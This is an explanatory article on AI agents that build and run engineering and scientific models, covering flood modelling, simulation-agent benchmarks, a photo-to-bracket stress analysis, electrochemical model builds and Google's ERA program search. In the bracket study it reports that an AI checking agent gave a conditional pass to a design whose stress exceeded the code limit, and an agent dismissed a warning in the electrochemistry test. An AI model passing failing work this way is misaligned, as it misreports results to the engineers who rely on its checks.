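# AI agents that do expert scientific and engineering modelling, and the engineer's role

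## What engineering modelling involves and what counts as expert level

A model is a set of equations or a program that predicts how a physical, biological or social system behaves, such as how high a river will rise after a storm. Engineers and scientists use models when finding out by trial would be too slow, expensive or dangerous. Specialists used to build each model themselves, usually with software that other specialists had written, but AI agents now do a growing part of this work. These agents run on language models such as Claude or GPT, which take in and produce text and are different from the models that engineers build. Whether agents work at expert level depends on the part of the job and on who judges it.

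### A flood model from question to signature

*Ten iterative steps in development and evaluation of environmental models*, by Jakeman, Letcher and Norton, divides modelling into ten steps, though other accounts divide it differently. As summarised in *Ten steps applied to development and evaluation of process-based biogeochemical models* (Robson, Hamilton and colleagues, 2008), they run from defining the model's purpose to judging whether the finished model is useful. Modellers repeat the steps as they work. For example, a town might want a rainfall-runoff model for its flood warnings. Such a model calculates the flow at a point on a river from the rain that falls on its catchment, the land that drains to that point.

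Modelling starts with deciding what to predict. Suppose a town needs flood warnings for a river that drains 300 square kilometres of hills upstream. Catchments of 10 to 500 square kilometres respond to heavy rain within a few hours, according to the *Manual on Flood Forecasting and Warning* (2011) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and water. Rivers that drain more than 10,000 square kilometres take weeks to respond. The town needs to know whether the water at its gauge will pass the alarm level, early enough to close roads and move people. Lead time is the hydrologists' term for the time between making a forecast and the moment it applies to. An accurate model that takes two hours to run may be useless on this river, which is why WMO's *Flood Forecasting and Early Warning* (2013) includes computing time and robustness among the grounds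 for choosing a model, even if some accuracy is lost. Somebody also has to decide how many false alarms the town will accept to avoid one missed flood, because measurement can't determine that number.

The modeller next chooses which processes to include, such as rain landing on leaves, soaking into soil, running off roads and seeping down to groundwater. Snowmelt matters in some catchments and hardly at all in others. According to the WMO guide, modellers often neglect how a flood recedes, though this determines when emergency vehicles can get back in. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) describes how the modeller's understanding of the catchment becomes an explicit conceptual model, then a set of equations, then code. A process left out at the start will be missing from the final program, however well the code is written.

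For the equations, *Reclaiming First Principles* (2026) offers a compact example with five stores of water. One holds the rain that vegetation catches, one the moisture in the unsaturated soil, two more feed the fast and the slow flow to the river, and the last adds up the discharge. The equations follow from conservation of mass. For a store that holds an amount of water *s*,

d*s*/d*t* = inflow − outflow.

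This does not specify how fast the store drains, so the modeller has to add a rule. A common rule makes the outflow proportional to the water in the store: outflow = *k* × *s*, where *k* is a drainage rate.

The modeller finds *k* by calibration, because no instrument measures it directly. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output agrees with measurements, here the past records of rain and flow. People do this by hand or with an optimisation program that maximises a measure of fit, such as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. The UK's national flood forecasting system has used a simple model of this family, and *Asymptotic differences between a lumped probability-distributed rainfall-runoff model* (2023) concludes that without calibration the model cannot properly reproduce the shape of the flow curve in seasons with different average rainfall.

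The WMO sets three aims for calibration. The model should reproduce the measured curve at every forecast point, each parameter should have the effect its designer intended, and parameter values should vary realistically across the river basin. An optimiser that maximises the fit addresses only the first aim. The other two need someone to notice unrealistic results, such as values that make a steep rocky valley drain more slowly than the marsh beside it.

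Software called a solver then computes a numerical solution to the model's equations, step by step through time, which adds further errors. For a fast store with *k* = 0.5 per hour and no rain, the exact solution is an exponential decay that leaves 36.8% of the water after two hours. The simplest numerical method, which holds the outflow constant within each time step, leaves 25% with one-hour steps, 31.6% with half-hour steps and 34.4% with quarter-hour steps. The error roughly halves each time the step halves, as theory predicts for this method. These results are good evidence that the code is right and that one-hour steps are too long.

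Engineers call this verification, which means checking that the program solves the equations correctly. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), divides it into two parts. Code verification compares the program's output with a known solution, as with the draining store. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the result the client will use, where nobody has the exact answer, usually by repeating the run with finer steps. Calibration can hide this error. With one-hour steps, an optimiser would choose a *k* of about 0.39 instead of 0.5, because the wrong value makes the crude method reproduce the true drainage. The fit would look perfect, but the forecasts would be wrong once somebody shortened the time step.

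Validation checks whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. WMO treats it as a fundamental rule that a model must be tested on data that were not used to calibrate it. The test period should contain several floods, which may take two years or more of records, and the comparison covers the height of the peak, its timing in hours and the total volume of water. The test conditions should also suit the model's purpose. The validation part of ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* gives the example of a traffic model, which should be tested on the rush hour and not on a quiet Sunday. It also distinguishes the conditions in which a model has been tested from those in which people intend to use it. If the largest flood in the town's records is one that comes every ten years on average, a forecast of a hundred-year flood is an extrapolation, and good agreement with past floods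 does not validate it.

Professions use "verification" and "validation" differently. Hydrologists, like WMO (2025) in its guidelines, use "verification" for comparing forecasts with observed flows, which is much closer to what a mechanical engineer calls validation. An engineer or agent told to "verify the flood model" could do either job and report the task as complete.

Then somebody has to interpret the output. If the forecast peak is 3.9 metres and the alarm level is 4.0, someone still has to judge whether to wake the town at three in the morning. The people who make these decisions often have little contact with the model. According to the WMO manual, in the UK the Met Office supplies weather forecasts, the Environment Agency issues flood warnings, and local authorities and the emergency services act on them. The person who closes a road has probably never seen the model's calibration.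 The last step is the sign-off, in which a qualified person formally approves the result and takes responsibility for it.

### Black-box and white-box models

The town could have bought a black-box flood model, with no stores and no conservation law in it. Such a model could be a formula that relates the water level upstream to the level in the town three hours later, with coefficients derived from past records. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) defines a black-box model as one whose parameters belong to no part of the real system and that has no support outside the measured range. A white-box model takes its structure from the laws of physics, and its parameters are properties of real things, such as the width of a channel or the mass of a wheel. An engineer can check each parameter against a survey or a data sheet, and can change it when the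 real thing changes.

Most models fall between purely physical and purely data-driven. The five-store model conserves mass, as physics requires, but its drainage rates are fitted to data. Hydrologists call such models conceptual, and according to WMO they are the most widely used type in flood forecasting, partly because flood managers can understand them. WMO recommends purely data-driven models where the forecast point has a gauge with a long record and the lead time is short. Detailed physical models are worthwhile where forecasters need predictions for places without a gauge and have good terrain data.

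A good fit does not show which kind of model one has, or whether a white-box model represents the system's workings correctly. Frochte and Schmidt give the example of two linked parts that move as one, where friction acts on only one of them. A model with the friction on the wrong part produces exactly the same motion, and the difference appears when someone redesigns one of the parts. Similarly, a model with trees that use a lot of water and a model with deep soil may fit a catchment's record of low flows equally well, but their predictions differ once the trees are felled.

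Researchers were automating the choice of equations long before language models. The program PRET and a method called inductive process modelling assembled candidate models from hand-coded knowledge and calibrated each one against measurements. Equation discovery by sparse regression uses little of that knowledge. It searches a long list of possible mathematical terms for the few that reproduce the data.

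### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line, files and a simulator, and decides its own next step. The program around the model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop that the mainstream harnesses share. On the flood job, the harness would combine the task, a list of the available tools and everything that has happened so far into one text and send it to the language model. The language model returns a request to use a tool, say to run the simulation with *k* = 0.4. The harness runs the simulation, adds the result to the text and sends it back, condensing the text first if it has grown too long. The loop ends when the language model returns a final result instead of another tool request, though developers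 often add other limits, such as a maximum number of rounds.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for calling something a harness: it must have a loop, tools that can change something outside the language model, active management of what the language model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the language model follows instructions. For the flood model, such a control could be a few lines of ordinary code that reject any delivered result in which more water leaves the catchment than the rain and the stores supplied. Programmers also use "harness" for software that runs tests on a finished system.

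Forecasting centres have used scripts to automate routine work for decades. A script downloads the rainfall every hour, runs the model and writes out the water level, in the order its programmer set. If the rain gauge starts reporting in inches, the script either stops or computes the wrong flood level. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system with predefined paths a workflow, even if a language model carries out one of the steps, and keeps the word "agent" for systems in which the language model directs the process. An agent could open the gauge file, find the new unit and convert it. It could also try to repair something that was not broken, which a script never does.

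An assistant that answers questions may explain very well how to calibrate a rainfall-runoff model, but the engineer still does the calibrating. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the single answer as a limiting case of an agent, one that calls the language model once and takes no other action.

An agent's loop has to do more in modelling than in most programming. Software tests return pass or fail, but a simulator returns curves, and Frochte and Schmidt point out that the agent itself then has to judge whether they are close enough to the measurements. No tool in the loop checks the physics unless somebody builds one in. Agents also differ in how much of the job they do. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that carry out a stage of the research and then hand control back from systems that run the whole cycle, including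 choosing the hypothesis. An agent that receives the town's question, data and alarm level belongs to the first group, even if it works all night without help.

### Four meanings of "expert level"

People who call an agent's modelling "expert level" may be using any of four standards, and one flood model can meet some of them and fail the rest.

The easiest claim to establish is that the agent beat published methods on a numerical score. A program computes this score from the model's output, and the agent's task is to improve it. Ten years of hourly flows contain almost 88,000 values, and a flood on this river is over in a day or so, so a model can have the best average fit and still predict the peak three hours late. It also matters which published methods the agent beat, and whether anyone had tuned them with the same effort.

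"Expert level" can also mean that the agent matched a named specialist on the same task. This comparison is fairer in one way, since both had the same data and the same question, but it depends on one person. Suppose the town's gauge reads too low in large floods because water flows round it. A hydrologist who knows the river corrects for this, so her model fits the faulty record worse than the agent's does, and the agent scores higher even though its flood model is worse. If the hydrologist doesn't know about the error, the two models agree closely and both are wrong.

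Acceptance, meaning the checks a client makes before taking over a delivered model, is a different standard. The town has specified the quantities it cares about and the accuracy it needs, so a simple conceptual model may pass even if it doesn't beat any previous record. A model as good as the specialist's may fail because it takes forty minutes to run or needs radar data that the town does not receive.

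A certifier's approval depends on rules that barely address accuracy. Suppose the town is in the United States and wants to reuse its model to revise its flood insurance map. Federal Emergency Management Agency regulations (FEMA, 2018) require that a government agency responsible for flood control or flood plain land has reviewed and accepted the program used for the analysis. The program must come with source code and manuals and be available to everyone the map affects. A registered professional engineer or, where appropriate, a licensed land surveyor must certify the analysis. A program that an agent wrote last week fails the first condition, even if it scores well and the town is happy with its warnings.

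FEMA's *Current Nationally Accepted Hydrologic Models*, the agency's list of programs that have met the conditions, still includes one from 1991. FEMA requires calibration to actual floods for some programs and only prefers it for others. A separate list of local programs includes one that FEMA accepts only in the Denver area. FEMA says that it has not independently evaluated the technical soundness of any of these programs, and that professional engineers are ultimately responsible for applying them properly and for the accuracy of the results.

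## How an agent sets up, runs and repairs a simulation

Engineers who run simulations spend much of their time writing input files and correcting them until the solver produces a result. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) lists ten benchmarks for agents that do this work, known as computer-aided engineering (CAE). Half of the benchmarks use OpenFOAM, a free program that computes the flow of liquids and gases. An OpenFOAM case is a folder of text files, so an agent can edit it with the same tools it uses for code.

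### One case from request to result

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much pressure hot air loses flowing through a square duct with a bend. The engineer gives the agent the size of the duct, the mass of air that enters each second, the air's temperature, and the pressure at both ends. The agent finds a similar duct among the tutorials (worked examples) that come with OpenFOAM and copies its files into a new folder.

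The folder has three subfolders. The first, `0`, contains the starting and boundary values, with one file each for velocity, pressure and temperature. `constant` holds the properties of the air and the turbulence model, and `system` holds the mesh description, the time controls and the numerical methods. The agent changes the entries that the request mentions, such as the mass flow, and keeps the tutorial's values for the rest.

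The agent then runs `blockMesh`, a program that divides the duct into thousands of small cells and labels the outer surfaces as inlet, outlet and walls. The solver will balance mass, momentum and energy in every cell. Each file in the `0` folder must give a boundary condition for every surface. One misspelt name would stop the solver, so the agent first checks that the names match.

The first solver run stops within seconds, and its log ends with a message that the keyword `div(phi,(p|rho))` is undefined. The keyword refers to the term in the energy equation that describes how the flow carries pressure divided by density from one cell to the next. The tutorial used another form of the equation, so its files contain no numerical method for this term, and the agent adds a line to specify one. In their prompt, Shi and Zhang tell agents to copy such keywords exactly and warn them that the vertical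 bar means division, not "or".

The second run continues without an error message, but the residuals, which measure how far the equations are from balancing, stop falling. The agent rereads the boundary conditions and finds that it set the inlet pressure to the value in the request. But the mass flow and the outlet pressure already determine the inlet pressure, so in general no flow satisfies all three conditions. The agent lets the solver compute the inlet pressure instead, and the third run converges. The agent then reports the average inlet pressure minus the outlet pressure. A careful agent would add that the computed inlet pressure differs from the one in the request.

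The job took four calls to OpenFOAM, one for the mesh and three for the solver. The agent could tell which line to add from the error message about the undefined keyword, but the only symptom of the inlet pressure problem was that the residuals did not fall. If the agent had entered the wrong viscosity for the air, the run would have ended normally, with a wrong pressure loss and no symptom of the error.

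### General harnesses against specialised systems

The first OpenFOAM agents divided this work among several roles. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of six agents: one plans the files, one makes the mesh, one writes the input, one runs the solver, one diagnoses errors and one visualises the result. With the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system completed 88.2% of 110 simulations. Without the agent that diagnoses errors, it completed 56.4%.

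Shi and Zhang tested whether such a division is still necessary. They used four general programming harnesses without adding specialised agents or search systems: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, CodeWhale with DeepSeek V4, and opencode with Qwen3.5-Plus. The main test was FoamBench, whose 110 cases are variations on eleven base cases from OpenFOAM's tutorials. A case counts as solved if the agent's velocity and pressure fields are close enough to those of a reference run. Claude Code solved 106 cases, or 96.4%.

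| Benchmark | Cases | Specialised system | Best general harness | Weakest general harness | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench | 110 | 97 | 106 | 85 | Fields close to a reference run |
| MetaOpenFOAM v1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | Run converges |
| MetaOpenFOAM v2 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | Run converges |
| NL2FOAM | 21 | 21 | 21 | 18 | Run converges |
| MCP-SIM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 | Run converges |
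| FEABench | 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Target value within 10% |

The four benchmarks with full scores in the middle of the table test only whether the run converges. A converged run with the wrong viscosity would pass, so these scores are little evidence of accuracy.

On FoamBench, the general harnesses had to pass a stricter test than the specialised systems. Shi and Zhang copied the specialised systems' results from the original papers, and Yue and colleagues had counted every case that ran, whether or not its fields were right. The general harnesses also used much newer language models, and the choice of model matters a great deal. Foam-Agent completed 59.1% of the cases with GPT-4o, 29 points fewer than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the gap between Foam-Agent and Claude Code was 8 points. Shi and Zhang acknowledge that better language models may explain part of that gap, and they ran each configuration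 only once. Their results are good evidence that a general harness is now sufficient for tasks like these, but they don't rule out that specialised roles would improve results with the same language model.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, have since rerun Foam-Agent with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the 110 basic cases and 16 harder ones. Foam-Agent originally completed 62.5% of the harder cases, according to *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026), which would make about 85% of all 126. In the rerun it completed 59.5% of the 126. One likely reason for the drop is that Foam-Agent was designed for OpenFOAM version 10 and the rerun used version 13, in which users start solvers with a different command. Yin and colleagues' own system, a coding agent with written instructions for each stage of the work, completed 97.6% with the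 same language model, but fewer than half of its results met the accuracy requirements.

Specialised systems are cheaper, however. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports that, in a trial on 30 OpenFOAM tasks, Foam-Agent and an older system, MetaOpenFOAM, cost roughly a tenth as much per task as a general coding agent with a small adapter. But the coding agent produced more complete and better cases.

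### Tutorials, self-critique and repeated runs

Shi and Zhang also varied the information they gave the best harness. It solved 89 of the 110 FoamBench cases (80.9%) without tutorials, 102 with optional access to them, and 106 when it had to read the relevant tutorial before writing anything. Tutorials produced the largest gain of any information they supplied. On 45 tasks from SimBench, a benchmark for a program that simulates machines and vehicles, compulsory reading raised the number solved only from 22 to 25.

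FoamBench probably exaggerates the value of tutorials, because its cases are adapted from tutorials and an agent that finds the right one has most of the answer. The prompt also helps, since it runs to several pages and contains advice that fits particular cases. For example, one of FoamBench's eleven base cases is shallow water flowing over a square bump, and the prompt includes an instruction to keep a special water depth of 0.009 metres around a bump, even if the request asks for uniform starting conditions. An engineer who wanted a uniform depth would get the wrong simulation. Shi and Zhang say that the prompt encodes engineering judgement, and they list too much trust in the tutorial among the causes of failure.

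The harness solved 106 cases both with and without an instruction for the agent to criticise its own files before starting the solver. The reviewer in Foam-Agent has a large effect, but it works from the errors of a failed run, whereas before a run the agent can only reread what it has just written. After a failed run, the last line of the log can show an undefined keyword that the agent would easily miss in a dozen files.

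The number of attempts mattered much more. Shi and Zhang counted how many cases the harness solved within a given number of calls to OpenFOAM programs. Reading and editing files did not count toward that number.

| OpenFOAM calls allowed | Cases solved (of 110) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 79 | 71.8% |
| 3 | 85 | 77.3% |
| 5 | 99 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 106 | 96.4% |

Most cases need one call to make the mesh and another to run the solver, so an agent with a single call cannot finish them even if every file is perfect. This, not repair, explains the jump from 0.9% to 71.8%. The agent got the 79 cases in the second row right the first time. Repair can explain at most the other 27, and probably explains fewer, because some cases need three or more calls even from a faultless agent. They require extra preparation, such as a call to `setFields`, which fills part of the domain with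 water before a simulated dam breaks.

### Problems that need a correct number

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is much harder for the same harnesses. It contains 15 problems from the tutorials of COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial program for simulating heat, stress, electricity and other physics. COMSOL uses the finite element method, which divides an object into a mesh of small pieces and solves the equations approximately on each. The problems include heat flow through solid objects, the vibration of a beam and the price of a stock option. The agent receives a written description and must write the commands that build the geometry, assign the materials, choose the physics, make the mesh, solve the equations and export one number. *FEABench* counts a problem as solved if this number is within 10% of the correct value.

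Their best method produced commands that COMSOL could execute 88% of the time. But a command can run and still set a temperature in the wrong unit, so they added a second language model that checks the work against the problem description and a rough estimate made beforehand. In Shi and Zhang's test, the two strongest general harnesses each solved 5 of the 15 problems, the same number they list for the specialised system. The other two each solved 3, but with only 15 problems a difference of one or two means little. The low scores may be partly due to there being far fewer public examples of COMSOL commands than of ordinary code.

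*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a test of an agent on six problems, two of them from FEABench, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another commercial program, Abaqus. The agent succeeded in 16 of 18 runs, including all three attempts at each FEABench problem. On those two problems, it came within 0.04% of the reference value for a vibrating beam and within 8% for a tapered beam bending under its own weight. Two problems are too few to show that agents have improved on FEABench as a whole, particularly since the harness also differed.

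Lei and colleagues' agent builds the model in steps, such as defining the geometry or applying the loads, and checks each step before going on. It reads properties back from the model and also looks at rendered pictures, since an arrow pointing the wrong way is easier to see in a picture than in a list of coordinates. The 18 runs needed 134 repairs. In 117 of these repairs, the agent corrected the step it was working on. The other 17 dealt with eight faults that had passed earlier checks and came to light only when other steps depended on them. The agent repaired seven of these faults. The eighth was a mismatch of units between two steps, which surfaced when the agent extracted the results. The agent's attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer.

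The other failed run produced a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, so compression appeared as tension or the reverse. Neither the agent's checks nor the reviewer, a more capable language model standing in for a human engineer, caught the error. Lei and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is that faults go undetected, and they recommend checks in ordinary code that compare one step with another.

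### From a photograph to a code check

These benchmarks start from a written description of the problem. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) starts instead from a single photograph of a zinc-plated steel bracket held against a wall. Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to infer everything else. They estimated the dimensions by comparing the bracket with the hand in the picture, and assumed that the material was mild steel and the shelf load was 200 newtons, the weight of about 20 kilograms.

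From these assumptions they made a mesh with 171,504 nodes, the points at which the program calculates displacement. They ran seven analyses with different loads, materials, meshes and ways of fixing the bracket to the wall. They then checked the results against a design code, the official rules for such structures. The whole job took 22 minutes and cost about one dollar. Wilke estimates that an engineer would need two to four days.

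Wilke placed quality gates between the stages, where one agent inspects another's work and rejects it, passes it or passes it conditionally. After a rejection, a coordinating agent sends the work back with instructions, up to five times before it calls a human. A conditional pass lets the work continue but records a warning for the reviewing engineer.

At the first gate, the inspecting agent compares the mesh with the photograph. It counts the holes itself rather than relying on the count from the agent that made the mesh, and traces the outline for gaps. At the second gate, an agent repeats the main analysis on a coarser mesh, the solution verification described earlier. The largest deflection changed by 2.7%, slightly over the 2% limit, and the agent gave a conditional pass. The peak stress changed by 29%, but the agent discounted this because the peak lay where the model holds the bracket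 rigidly, and computed stress at such a point keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. The third gate is a comparison of the results with limits from hand calculations, and it also ended in a conditional pass.

The last gate checks the bracket against the design code, and the bracket failed. The stress at the bend was 480 megapascals (MPa), and the limit was 133. An agent then proposed doubling the thickness to 5 millimetres and ran the analysis again. The stress fell to 157 MPa, still above the limit, but the assessment recorded a conditional pass. One line of ordinary code comparing the two numbers would have returned a failure. Wilke acknowledges that the gates are themselves language models and can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents they check. No gate sent any work back in this run, so the run does not show whether sending work back would have corrected a fault.

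Wilke then measured the bracket:

| Dimension | Agents' estimate (mm) | Measured (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm length | 125 | 150 |
| Width | 25 | 25 |
| Thickness | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Hole diameter | 5 | 6 |
| First hole to edge | 25 | 12.5 |
| Third hole to edge | 100 | 119.5 |

Five of the ten dimensions that Wilke checked were outside the agents' stated margin of 15%. The gates could not have caught these errors, because the first compared the mesh with the same photograph that the wrong dimensions came from, and the later ones used those dimensions in their own calculations. The gates checked whether the agents had analysed the modelled bracket correctly, but finding the wrong dimensions required measuring the real one.

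The verdict is the same after the correction, but by luck. For a given load and width, the deflection of a simple beam grows with the cube of its length and shrinks with the cube of its thickness. The real arm is 1.2 times as long and 1.2 times as thick as the agents thought, so the two errors cancel exactly in the hand calculation of the deflection. The calculated stress at the bend falls from 480 to 400 MPa, which is still three times the limit. If the agents had misjudged only the length, the real bracket would have bent 73% further than they calculated. The load was also a guess, which measuring the bracket cannot correct. According to the agents' analysis, the bracket can safely carry 46 newtons, so it would pass if it only had to hold a few paperbacks. Wilke leaves the final approval to a professional engineer.

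### Nine builds from one written guide

In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and left the agent as little to guess as possible. They wanted a model of an electrode that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Such a model is difficult to solve because its processes affect one another. The current makes the liquid more alkaline, the alkaline liquid absorbs carbon dioxide, and the resulting shortage reduces the current.

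The researchers wrote an 18-section guide with every equation, parameter and numerical method. It divides the work into five stages, from a simplified liquid with 400 unknowns to the full model with 1,480, and specifies the checks and plots for each. The agent translates the guide into a Julia program. Researchers approved each stage in three of the builds. In six others, three with Claude Opus 5 and three with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, the agent worked through the guide without human help.

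All nine models gave nearly the same results. They agreed with an equivalent COMSOL model to within 0.7% of the peak current that produces carbon monoxide, and with one another to within 0.04%. Their calibrated parameters also matched closely. For example, the exchange current density, which describes how readily the reaction runs, averaged 106.56 amperes per square metre in the autonomous Opus builds and 106.51 in the Sonnet builds.

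This agreement came after much human correction. Several researchers had repeatedly built the model from earlier versions of the guide, using Claude Opus 4.6 and then 4.7, and revised the guide whenever the results differed. Five of the first six builds contained the same sign error, which made carbon dioxide leave the system at a boundary where it should have entered. The guide had not stated which direction was positive. Another early version of the guide gave two formulas for how fast substances spread through the porous electrode, and their results differed by a factor of 3.54. No agent mentioned the conflict. An agent found the cause after a researcher noticed that two builds disagreed and asked it to compare them.

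The team also used the COMSOL model to find mistakes in the guide. The 0.7% therefore shows that agents can follow a guide faithfully after people have corrected it against the same reference, but it does not measure how close an agent would come with a device nobody had modelled before.

The agent also had some access to earlier results, but copying is unlikely to explain the agreement. The guide lists expected values at its checkpoints, about twenty of which came from the first of the nine builds, and the agent's stored notes from previous sessions included an exchange current density of about 106.5. Castro and colleagues therefore ran a tenth build without the notes and got 106.59. Other quantities for which the agent had no target, such as the full curve of current against voltage, agreed just as closely.

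The researchers planted one error in each of four copies of a guide and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8 to see how an agent handles faulty instructions. The agent found a reversed sign and a wrong unit by itself, both of which contradicted something else in the guide. It needed a hint to find a missing term in a conservation law, even though the omission made the equations unsolvable.

The agent never found the fourth error. The researchers had removed a correction for the porous material consistently throughout the guide. The solver converged at every stage and the model conserved charge. Calibration then hid most of the error, much as it can hide the effect of an overly long time step in a flood model. The finished model reproduced the measured currents, but with an exchange current density 41% below that of every other build. One check had given a result at the very edge of its expected range,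 but the agent dismissed this by citing a conductivity that the same error had inflated.

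## Searching for better scientific models against a score

An agent that sets up a simulation needs only one working run, but other systems write hundreds of versions of a program and keep the one with the best score, such as the smallest average forecast error. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in May 2026.

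### How ERA chooses the next program

The user gives ERA a task description, the data and a way to compute the score. The user can also add a research idea, such as a summary of a published method. ERA sends all this and an existing program to a language model, which returns a rewritten Python program. ERA runs the new program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and computes its score. It then includes the score and output logs in the prompt for later rewrites.

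The language model doesn't choose which program to rewrite next. A search algorithm does that by a fixed rule, so ERA is closer to a workflow with predefined paths than to an agent. The algorithm keeps every program in a tree, where each new program is a child of the one that the language model rewrote. Before each rewrite, it computes a value for every program *u* in the tree and picks the program with the highest:

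value(*u*) = *R*(*u*) + *c* × (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *V*(*u*))

*R*(*u*) is the program's rank among all programs so far, from worst to best. *n* is the number of programs in the tree. *V*(*u*) counts the program and all its descendants, and *N* is the sum of these counts over the tree. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores, and Aygün and colleagues found that *c* = 1 works well. The first term is larger for programs with good scores, and the second is larger for programs that the search has rarely built on. The formula uses ranks instead of raw scores because scores from different tasks have different units.

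Suppose the town with the flood warnings asks ERA for a program that forecasts the river level three hours ahead. Each program gets a score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a rank from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. The scores in this example are invented. The starting program, S, uses only the upstream water level and scores 0.60. The language model rewrites it into program A, which also uses rainfall and scores 0.70.

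The tree now has two programs, with *V* = 2 for S and *V* = 1 for A, so *N* = 3. The value of S is 0 + ½ × √3/3 = 0.29, and the value of A is 1 + ½ × √3/2 = 1.43. The algorithm picks A, but the rewrite, B, scores only 0.65. With three programs and *N* = 6, the values are 0.20 for S, 1.27 for A and 0.91 for B, so the algorithm picks A again. Three more rewrites of A also fail to beat it:

| Program | Score | *R* | *V* | Value |
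|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | 0.0 | 6 | 0.09 |
| A | 0.70 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.12 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.67 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 |

A is still the best program, but C now has a slightly higher value, so the search moves to C. Perhaps C added a soil moisture store but gave it a poor drainage rate, and the next rewrite corrects the rate and reaches 0.74. A search that always extended the best program would still be rewriting A. In ERA's real searches, the best score usually stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

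### Forty methods for single-cell data

ERA's largest set of results comes from genomics. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. Laboratories and instruments introduce systematic differences into the data, known as batch effects, which make similar cells look different. Batch integration removes these effects and should keep the real differences between cells. Biologists have nearly 300 tools for this. A public benchmark, OpenProblems, scores such tools on 13 measures and six datasets totalling about 1.7 million cells.

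Aygün and colleagues ran the searches on a separate dataset and used the benchmark only for the final comparison, which guards well against programs that merely fit the test. Each search produced 500 programs and took about seven hours. In nine cases, the prompt included a summary of a published method, and ERA's version beat the original in eight.

The best program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method. The language model's prompt described another method, BBKNN, which links each cell to its most similar neighbours in every batch. At the 429th attempt, the model added a ComBat correction before the search for neighbours. When the researchers made the same change to the published BBKNN by hand, it improved too. This is strong evidence that the gain came from an idea specialists can understand and reuse, rather than from a quirk of the program's code.

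In total, ERA produced 87 methods, and 40 of them beat every published method on the benchmark:

| Source of the idea | Methods | Better than all published methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ten published methods and one search without an idea | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of these 11 methods | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, another AI research tool | 12 | 1 |

Pairs succeeded about as often as single methods, so they make up most of the 40 mainly because the researchers tried so many. Ideas from the two AI research tools did worse, with 5 successes out of 21. ERA also beat the published methods without any research idea, using a program that resembles ComBat, though ideas from papers raised the best score further.

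A referee who assessed the genomics work considered the gains minimal for most of the 40 methods and modest for the best one, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. The referee would have preferred a completely new approach over a recombination, and also questioned the benchmark, because its cell types come partly from other models and a program that removes differences between patients probably removes real biology too. ERA's higher score may therefore not mean better data for biologists.

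### COVID-19 forecasts with revised data

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a forecasting hub for COVID-19. Every week, dozens of teams forecast new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each place and week, they submit 23 quantiles, such as the level that admissions have a 5% chance of exceeding. The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble forecast, which is the benchmark. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises forecasts for missing the outcome and for needlessly wide ranges, so a lower score is better.

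Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on the 2024–25 season after most of it was over. They ran a new search for every two weeks of the season, chose the program that did best over the preceding six weeks, and used it to forecast the following weeks. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the ensemble's 29.1.

However, every search used the hospital data as they stood on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so models run on revised data were compared with forecasts that the hub's teams had made from provisional numbers. Aygün and colleagues state in their methods that they ignored such differences, and none of the referees' reports mentions them.

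Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured the effect. They work on epidemic forecasting in Karlsruhe and London and had no part in ERA. They obtained ERA's forecasts from its developers and sorted them by how much the latest available figure had later changed:

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
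|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

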